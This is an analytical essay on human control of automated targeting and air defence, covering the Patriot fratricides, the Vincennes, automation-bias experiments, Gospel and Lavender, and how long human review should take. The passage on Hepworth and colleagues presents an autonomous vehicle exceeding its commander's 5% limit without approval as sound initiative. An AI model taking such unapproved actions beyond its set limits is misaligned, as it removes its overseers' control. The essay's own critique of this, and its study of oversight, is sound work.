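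Writers on targeting sometimes blur this distinction. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, wants commanders to keep the final say over lethal force but calls this keeping a human on the loop, which would let the system act without a commander's approval. Crifasi more usefully proposes that Army doctrine should fix the points at which a person must intervene.

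### Supervising everything except the decision

In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that people should supervise most of the decision cycle but carry out one step themselves. They write about cognitive warfare, the contest over what people believe and how they decide, in which public opinion may shift while a staff is still assessing it. They argue that a headquarters currently samples its surroundings only a few times, mostly early in the cycle, and then works at human speed on information that is going out of date.

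In this view, the commander would oversee the decision cycle instead of working inside it. The commander would set the intent, parameters and criteria for engagement, and machines would observe, interpret and carry out orders within those limits, sampling the surroundings far more often than a person does. A person would still make the decision. Murray and colleagues call delegating it an "unacceptable exchange" because it would give up accountability for the use of force to gain speed.

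A person who must make every decision limits how fast the whole system can work. Suppose a cycle takes 20 minutes, with ten for observing and interpreting, two for deciding and eight for acting. If machines do everything except the deciding ten times faster, the cycle falls to 3.8 minutes, and the decision takes up more than half of it. However fast the machines become, the cycle cannot take less than two minutes, and one person can make no more than 30 such decisions an hour. If faster sensing also finds more targets, more decisions wait for that person.

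The arrangement should still improve each decision. The person would start with information that is one minute old instead of ten, and the machines could keep monitoring while the person deliberated for two minutes. If a vehicle turned into a hospital car park, the system could withdraw its recommendation.

The bottleneck would disappear if one decision could cover many attacks. A commander might decide once to destroy all the enemy's bridging vehicles on a stretch of river before dawn, and machines might then carry out 30 strikes. Murray and colleagues don't specify how much a single decision may cover. If it may cover 30 strikes, much of the direct human control they want at the point of decision is lost.

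### Delegating the method to a machine

Hepworth and colleagues would delegate more to machines. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and want to replace it with *meaningful human command*, in which a machine acts by itself within a commander's intent. They argue that constant oversight needs a data link that an enemy can jam, and that it loses the speed that made the machine attractive. A machine could even divide its mission into parts and pass them to other machines, but the human commander and the unit would remain accountable.

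A fictional casualty evacuation illustrates the idea. A soldier needs surgery, but enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft, so the commander uses a driverless ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered track over a faster open one and a slower hidden one. The vehicle must put concealment ahead of speed, report at once if it becomes too exposed, and send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

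On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. It then meets a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7%, so it sends a message. The message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative expected of a human subordinate who understood the mission.

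For an ambulance they are probably right, since waiting in a radio dead zone could have killed the patient. But a weapon built on the same principle might attack outside its permitted area because it had lost contact, and an enemy could cause that loss of contact by jamming. A commander would have to separate limits a machine may stretch, such as journey time, from limits it may never cross, such as the area in which it may fire.

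The story is also weak evidence that machines can follow a commander's intent. An earlier assessment by Bunker concluded that shared understanding, intent, mission orders and initiative apply to machines only in part, and that mutual trust doesn't apply at all. Hepworth and colleagues keep Bunker's rating for trust but raise the other four to a "yes", largely because the vehicle in their own story managed them. They acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side and nobody has yet defined what it would mean for a machine.

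### Defence at machine speed

The best argument for this view is that ships and armoured vehicles have relied on advance limits for years. According to CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, the US Navy developed Aegis because its older weapons could not cope with many anti-ship missiles arriving almost at once. The Department of Defense describes an Aegis process that takes seconds, in which radar detects an object, computers merge data from several sensors into one track, operators select a weapon, and the system calculates when to fire and where to intercept.

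In automatic mode, the system does more of this work by following rules prepared beforehand. One hypothetical rule is to engage anything that flies below 100 metres, approaches the ship at more than 250 metres per second and does not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Supervisors need to know where such a rule might fail. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US specification for ship manuals, therefore requires a chapter on the combat system's capabilities and limitations, to help supervisors develop the ship's doctrine (its standing rules for fighting).

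Close-in weapons, a ship's last line of defence, have a range of up to about 15 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 50 seconds. If eight arrive together and an operator needs ten seconds for each, three will hit before the operator has considered them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, reports that several close-in weapons in automatic mode take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Even in that mode, the weapon acts only within set parameters.

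Armoured vehicle crews have even less time. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, about as long as a person needs to choose between two familiar keys. Protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist therefore have to act without waiting for the crew's approval. The crew decides beforehand whether to have the system on, for example when friendly infantry are walking beside the vehicle.

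Advance limits suit these tasks because an incoming missile is fast, heads for whatever the system is defending and has nobody on board. They suit Patriot less well. An engineer told Hawley that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is more likely.

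Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance was not to use that mode. The Army's confidence grew after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble, but the Army did not change its approach.

### How a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado

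At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Tornado was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

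The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals, and their display showed a symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed against such missiles.

The classification depended on flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Engineers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

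Several other safeguards had failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that its crew didn't know about. The battery could check one type of IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes for another type that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board concluded that the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

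The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's human-factors analysis for the US Army, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the system classified it. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board investigated this event using wreckage, flight data and witness statements, while Hawley mentions the time in passing.

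The length matters because the board also concluded that, if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short wait would then have saved two lives, but if the object had been a real missile, the Patriot crew might have died waiting. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and didn't focus on spotting false alarms.

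According to the board, people decided to launch, rather than missing their chance to veto a launch by the machine. But the crew had little to go on beyond the machine's classification and the missing IFF reply, which was already part of that classification. The people who set the criteria and the rules of engagement had made most of the decision long before.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence over the whole campaign a substantial success, with all nine threatening ballistic missiles engaged. But it found the system's largely automatic way of operating poorly suited to the conditions. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. If a system recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would still give about four false warnings alongside the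 nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong.

### What changed afterwards

After the Tornado's loss, commanders first kept Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take another look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and didn't know or had forgotten that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

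This was a veto arrangement that looked like an approval arrangement. The standby setting held the system back, so people could easily mistake removing it for a separate decision to fire, but removing it only allowed the machine to fire. An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who hadn't. Hawley thought that unfair because the evidence against the track was much clearer in hindsight.

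The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Every engagement needed specific permission, and getting it often takes too long against a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done. A similar restriction was still in place in 2017.

Slower reforms followed. The Army revised the software, added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. It also tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team in the battalion command post. In Britain, the RAF's commander recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

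These reforms addressed the right causes, but Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still too frequent in an operational test of the new software. In 2017 Hawley wrote that they still happened in tests, particularly when events did not follow the test script.

### Cases the limits did not foresee

The Tornado's loss supports the objection that no rule can cover every situation. The Patriot's rules didn't account for a friendly aircraft with a hidden IFF fault descending towards an isolated battery. Commanders may also write rules with the last disaster in mind. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi aircraft, which then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave its captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight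 655, killing all 290 people on board.

Supporters of advance limits can answer with narrower ones. The expected number of mistaken engagements is roughly

*friendly aircraft passing per hour × hours in automatic mode × chance of misidentifying each*

With 20 aircraft an hour and a one-in-10,000 chance of misidentifying each, a battery left in automatic mode for 30 days would make an average of 1.4 mistaken engagements. Using automatic mode only during missile warnings that total ten hours lowers the average to 0.02, and also routing nine in ten aircraft around the battery lowers it to 0.002. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this reason, and the RAF board noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the batteries were.

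Each restriction also creates a risk. If a missile arrives without warning, the automatic mode will be off, and criteria that fit only known Iraqi missiles may miss one that Iraq has just bought. A commander can judge these risks before a battle, with advice and some time to think, which is much of the appeal of setting limits in advance.

US policy is already close to this view. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Washington research institute CNAS (2023) published with annotations, requires engagements to stay within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's intentions. But the latest version requires only "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do this, whereas the previous version required the department to "ensure" it.

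### Supervisors who lose track

A person who no longer handles individual cases may not notice when the limits stop fitting the situation. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley explains that operators who have been outside the loop detect problems more slowly and take longer to work out what is happening. They also lose skill through lack of practice. In the drone experiments described earlier, many long delays occurred because operators hadn't noticed a problem.

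The operators' job becomes harder as well as duller, because to overrule a classification they have to know how the software reached it and when it tends to fail. Hawley concludes that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

Hawley nevertheless supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, where operators who checked every engagement could be overwhelmed. Crews would have to treat the system as fallible and train on difficult cases until they learned when to trust it. Shorter periods in automatic mode would also help, because a person can probably concentrate better through a 30-minute warning than through a 12-hour shift.

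### A veto needs as much understanding as an approval

To stop a wrong engagement, an operator must recognise that it is wrong, which takes the same evidence as deciding whether to approve it. The operator must also notice the engagement and finish assessing it before the deadline. *Meaning-less Human Control* asks whether anyone could reasonably do this in six seconds.

The best reply is to judge a system's safety as if nobody could veto its actions. A ship's automatic rules should be acceptable with nobody watching, so that an officer who occasionally catches a mistake provides extra protection. If the rules are acceptable only because someone might intervene within six seconds, the commander should narrow them or leave the automatic mode off.

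Case-by-case approval doesn't guarantee a better decision either. The Vincennes fired about four minutes after Flight 655 appeared on radar, and a human made the decision. The crew reported that the airliner was descending when their own system showed it climbing. The captain of another US warship, the Sides, had the same radar data and held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. More time and human approval were not enough for the Vincennes crew, who were in a gun battle and new to using Aegis in combat.

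Setting advance limits is much harder when the targets are people rather than missiles. Speed and direction can identify an incoming rocket, but no sensor reading identifies a militant so reliably, and the number of civilians nearby can change within minutes. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton argues that designers can and must choose how much weight to give the person and the machine. He suggests that the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza implicitly gave the Lavender system the authority to decide.

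An advance limit would have made that authority explicit. A commander would have had to sign an order to attack the people the software marked, knowing that, at the reported error rate, about one in ten was the wrong person. That order would be very hard to defend under the law of war. Approving the same list one name at a time, at 20 seconds each, could lead to nearly the same attacks without anyone signing such an order.

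## Does more time make human review better?

A compulsory wait loses some targets, so it is worthwhile only if reviewers use the time to find the machine's mistakes. People who favour waiting believe that bad recommendations get through mainly because reviewers are rushed. Others think that people defer to machines even when they have plenty of time, so a longer review would usually end in the same approval. Researchers can test the two explanations by giving people wrong advice and varying how long they have to judge it, but few have done this with soldiers.

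### Cadets who received wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the closest recent test, a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

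In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. So a short deadline doesn't always make people accept bad advice, at least when they have answered for themselves first and can see the information they need to check the advice.

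The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told testing was still going on. For the public, the two figures were almost equal. West Point's training in the use of AI may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the public's 52%, but adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap in automation bias.

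Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably too high. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

The 702 members of the public came from a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. An officer who has taken one short course on AI may therefore need closer supervision than one who has taken none. All participants had similar deadlines, so neither the survey nor the West Point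 experiment shows how an extra minute would have affected their decisions.

Officers may also defer to advice in general, not just to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. The robot and the human were almost equally persuasive.

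No group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, a commander who heard only the first recommendation might have acted on a view that one opposing argument would have changed. Tossell and colleagues recommend that systems present competing values together, which a longer wait doesn't do.

### The same task with and without a clock

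The clearest evidence that time matters comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Participants recruited online solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%. The main experiment had 316 participants, some of whom saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle while others saw no clock. Some saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise.

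| Condition | Time per puzzle | Accuracy | Agreement with inferior or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first, no clock | 76 seconds | 77% | 41% |
| Advice shown first, clock | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first, no clock | 79 seconds | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first, clock | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

When people saw the advice first, removing the time limit cut their agreement with faulty advice from 59% to 41%, so haste explains some of that agreement but not all of it. Some of the agreement was harmless, because a participant could check that an inferior medicine worked and accept it without looking for a better one. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right more often than not. A headquarters that looked only at overall accuracy might therefore not notice that rushing had led its reviewers to accept far more of the AI's mistakes.

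In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched time pressure on and off every five minutes. Participants who had worked under time pressure kept up much the same pace after it was removed. If soldiers behave the same way, a reviewer who has spent weeks approving targets in 20 seconds may still take about that long when given two minutes. A command that lengthens its reviews should therefore also retrain its reviewers.

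Time pressure also affects specialists, though sometimes in different ways. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts repeated the task two weeks later with AI advice. Half the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, the AI led an expert to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

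For estimates like these, researchers often measure how far advice moves a person:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 55%, the weight is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that the AI's influence was stronger when time was short. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. A planner estimating how many civilians are in a building could drift towards a machine's number in the same way, without obviously deciding to accept it.

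Older work on missile strikes also gives mixed results. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2010) describes an experiment in which people planned strikes with Tomahawk cruise missiles. They used the automation more often when they were short of time, but how they solved the problem did not measurably change. Mary Cummings, who also led the drone experiments described earlier, had tested a simple decision aid for redirecting Tomahawks in flight. That test showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

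### Unlimited time with nothing to check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people could think for as long as they liked. Each participant saw eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was chosen at random, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

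In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants reversed their identification 67% of the time when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

These are the most striking results for the view that people defer even when they have time to spare. But the symbol was no longer visible, so looking at the picture for longer could not have settled the question. People who changed their answer had also been less sure of it. In the laboratory, their average confidence was 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Listening to a second opinion when unsure is often sensible, but people were wrong to keep trusting a robot that had said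 it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time.

The West Point cadets had ten seconds at most, but in the easier rounds they could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they seldom adopted wrong advice. Holbrook and colleagues gave people unlimited time but no evidence, and most of them deferred to the advice. The participants and tasks differed, but being able to check the advice seems to matter at least as much as having more time.

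### Making people think before they see the advice

A system can also require people to think for themselves, through what researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each pictured meal and choose a replacement. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Another saw it only after clicking a button, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

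The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. On those questions, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing groups. The forcing groups found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so even the forcing groups did worse than people who never saw the faulty suggestion.

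The 30-second wait did not differ measurably from the other two methods. That is encouraging for supporters of compulsory delay, but these participants waited *before* they saw the suggestion, so they could study the picture and form their own view. A delay between recommendation and attack comes after the reviewer has seen the machine's answer, which may already have shaped what the reviewer looks for. A targeting system could apply the finding by showing the video for 30 seconds before revealing its classification.

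Forcing people to think has drawbacks too. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the forcing groups and the people who saw the suggestion at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to people also rejecting more good suggestions. Rejecting more good suggestions may be acceptable for a strike on a house, where a wrongful attack is much worse than a missed one, but not for missile defence. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best against bad advice. An armed force that chose its software by user preference could easily pick the version that made users least careful.

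More recent results suggest these methods are less dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The methods helped least with people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work where forcing functions made automation bias worse. Most of the evidence also concerns single decisions, while an officer may question a language model for an hour. According to *AI Watchdog*, nobody appears to have tested forcing as a defence against manipulation in a long conversation.

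Explanations do not easily replace extra review time. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on bad advice only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A paragraph on why a lorry is probably a missile launcher may therefore help less than a link to the three seconds of video that show the launcher.

### Where the five-second figure comes from

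The proposed legal minimum of five seconds between a lethal recommendation and an attack rests mainly on two kinds of research, neither of which involved approving a strike. Viteznik's article for ARI bases the lower limit on research on drivers who resume control of an automated car. With less than about three seconds, they can't build even a basic awareness of the traffic. Their awareness keeps improving up to about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less.

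This is good evidence that two seconds is too short, because anyone looking up at a new scene needs time to take it in, but it is weak evidence that five seconds is enough for reviewing a strike. A driver knows what a road looks like, can see most of what matters through the windscreen and has a few familiar actions to choose from. The benefit of extra time probably levels off at about seven seconds for drivers because by then they have seen most of the nearby cars. A strike reviewer may need to find out whether a family lives in a building, which could mean calling another analyst or opening last week's imagery, and seven seconds may not be enough even to open the file.

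The upper limit comes from research on combat identification, the task of telling friendly forces from enemies, which found that delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly less effective. Viteznik infers that waiting that long can do harm, and puts the minimum well below ten seconds. But the research concerned the age of the information, not how long a person thought about it. A vehicle moving at 60 kilometres per hour covers 167 metres in ten seconds, so an old position can be badly wrong. If the display keeps updating while the reviewer thinks, the reviewer sees the vehicle's current position. The finding therefore supports keeping the display live during a delay, but doesn't show that ten seconds of review is too long.

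Viteznik also cites the Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado as a decision made in less than ten seconds, but the RAF's board of inquiry put it at about a minute. If the board is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed five-second minimum and still fired on a friendly aircraft. That minimum is best understood as a guess at the least time a person would need to notice what a machine is about to do. People in the puzzle experiment took 41 seconds even when hurrying, and they had every fact they needed on the screen.

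### Gospel and Lavender

The reported Israeli use of AI in Gaza combines short reviews with nearly every other condition that could make a review fail. The two systems that have attracted the most attention since the war began in October 2023 are Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which reportedly proposed mainly buildings to attack, and Lavender, which reportedly marked people as suspected militants. Press reports cited by Amoroso and colleagues describe 100 new targets a day, superiors who rewarded volume, and approvals in about 20 seconds. Lavender was reportedly wrong about one in ten of the people it marked, who had only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

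A large rise in the number of targets needn't cut reviews to 20 seconds if commanders are willing to assign more people or attack more slowly. Reviewing 100 targets a day for ten minutes each would take less than 17 hours of work, which three reviewers could do in ordinary shifts. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 100 a day and the 20 seconds may describe different systems.

Longer reviews might not have helped much, because checking that a person is male can't reveal a mistake about his affiliation, whether the check takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. A reviewer would need information about the affiliation itself, preferably from a source the software didn't use. For example, if the software linked a man to a militant group through his phone, the reviewer might check whether he had bought the phone second-hand.

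The Israeli military disputes much of this account. It denies using AI to identify militants, has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and says analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, also think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They believe Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that people without privileged access can hardly establish what part such a system played in a particular attack.

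Outsiders therefore can't say how long a typical review took. If commanders accepted a level of confidence at which one person in ten was wrongly marked, individual reviewers had limited power to correct those errors. They would have needed evidence against a particular person and superiors willing to accept fewer targets.

### The Vincennes and the Navy's research on displays

People do not always defer to machines. In 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Members of the crew took it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending when their own Aegis system showed it climbing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine, the opposite of automation bias.

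Navy investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit new information to what they already expect. A confusing display may also have contributed. The system had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and given the old number to another aircraft, so a crew member who looked up the old number would have seen the other aircraft's altitude. The crew had about four minutes, and noticing a rising altitude takes a few seconds, so a clearer display might have helped them more than extra time.

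The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers watched experienced officers handle simulated air attacks and near-attacks. The officers mostly compared the features of a situation with patterns they knew, then chose from responses they had planned in advance. Their displays gave them too little support in demanding missions. They had to remember too much, confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and sometimes lost awareness of the overall situation. Time pressure and ambiguous information made several biases worse, including the tendency to look for evidence that confirms a first impression.

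TADMUS therefore supports the claim that hurry harms judgement, but its remedies were a better display and better training rather than more time. The display showed how a track had moved and listed the evidence for and against its being hostile. An officer who wrongly believed an aircraft was diving could have seen a plot of its climb on the same screen. The programme also trained teams to review their own mistakes after each exercise and to volunteer important information, so that a person who sees the correct altitude can correct a colleague who has misread it.

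These remedies suit a command that can't get more time, as in missile defence. Where a commander can provide more time, officers still need it to read the evidence against their first impression.

### What reviewers need besides time

For a reviewer to stop a bad recommendation, the available evidence must be able to expose the error, the reviewer must notice it, and the reviewer must then be willing to refuse. As a rough formula,

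*share of errors stopped = e × n × r*

Here *e* is the share of errors that can be detected from the evidence, *n* is the chance that the reviewer notices such an error, and *r* is the chance that a reviewer who has noticed it refuses. Extra time mainly raises *n*. In an invented example, *e* is 0.5, *n* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.7, so the reviewer stops 21% of errors. With unlimited time, *n* might rise to 1, and the reviewer would stop 35%. If the command instead kept the review time the same but raised *e* to 0.9 and *r* to 0.95, the reviewer would stop 51%.

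With different numbers, adding time could easily be the better choice. A reviewer who has excellent evidence but only two seconds to read it needs more time. The three quantities also affect one another, since a reviewer who expects to be overruled has little reason to examine the evidence carefully.

Raising *e* takes independent evidence. Another video feed adds little if the software has already used it to reach its answer, because the same shadow or mislabelled building can mislead both the software and the reviewer. A report from a person on the ground is more likely to reveal a different kind of error. When there is time, the reviewer should also see the evidence before the machine's conclusion, because people in the experiments often agreed with a wrong answer already on the screen.

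Raising *r* requires that officers be free to refuse. At present an officer may risk more blame for overriding the software than for approving its mistakes. A commander could reverse this by requiring a written reason for each approval but not for a refusal, and by accepting "I can't tell" as grounds for refusing. The force would lose some valid targets, but that will often be the better choice for targets such as houses, where a mistake may kill a family.

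Rewarding volume undermines all three. Reviewers judged by how many targets they approve have a reason to spend any extra minutes on more targets, to avoid calling for more evidence and to let doubtful cases through. Commanders could instead judge reviewers by the errors they catch. Airports already do something similar with baggage screeners, by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they examine. A targeting cell could mix in targets it knew to be false, provided the software made it impossible to attack them. The cell could also measure how much extra time helps its own reviewers by allowing 20 seconds for some of these targets and five minutes for others.

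## What is lost when a system chooses what the commander sees?

Filters and shortlists give reviewers time by removing most of the material, but they may also remove the evidence that would expose a mistake. Critics conclude that whoever designs the filter makes part of the commander's decision. Supporters answer that a commander who receives everything will overlook more than a decent filter would remove.

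### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The critics' most general argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations. In a 1956 textbook, W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different states something can be in. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of the book, explains that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the situation can present states. In its simplest form,

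*number of different outcomes ≥ number of situations ÷ number of responses*

Suppose a commander may meet 12 kinds of convoy, each needing different handling, but can choose from only four orders. There will be at least three different outcomes, so the commander can't always get the one they want.

Having a suitable order doesn't help a commander who can't tell which kind of convoy it is. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* therefore gives a second version of the law, in which the available information limits how well anyone can choose. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

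Applied to command, the argument runs as follows.

1. To control a situation, a commander needs a suitable response for each state that matters, and enough information to tell those states apart.
2. A battle has more such states than one person can keep in mind. Ten yes-or-no facts about a convoy, such as whether it is armed, already allow 1,024 combinations, while working memory holds about four chunks.
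3. Someone or something must therefore merge many states into a few before the commander sees them.
4. If two states look the same on the screen, the commander can't respond to them differently. Whatever merged them has taken a share of the control.

The second step exaggerates the problem, because many states call for the same response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment. If the rule is to hold fire whenever children are in a convoy, 512 of the 1,024 combinations lead to the same order, and a filter can merge them as long as it tells the commander that children are present.

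Commanders share control with software that chooses what they see, just as they have always shared it with the officers who brief them. But they can ask an officer what the briefing left out. Officers in different headquarters will also leave out different things, while the same software may drop the same kind of item in every headquarters that uses it.

### What 0.006% of the data can contain

According to the white paper on NATO's lessons-learned portal, a commander sees about 0.006% of drone data. For one drone that films all day, that would be about five seconds of video. Even a share this small is a poor measure of how much meaning is lost.

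An hour of video at two megabits per second takes up about 900 megabytes, most of which shows the same roads and roofs from one frame to the next. If a commander received 0.006% of that amount as plain text, they would have 54 kilobytes, or about 9,000 words. A much shorter report could describe everything of military interest in the hour.

A tiny omission can also be disastrous. The message "At least one child near SUV" takes up 27 bytes, so a system that left out only that message would still deliver almost 100% of the 900 megabytes. The important measure is the share of decision-changing facts that reach the commander, which is much harder to calculate because someone has to know what those facts were.

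### How reports of children faded at Uruzgan

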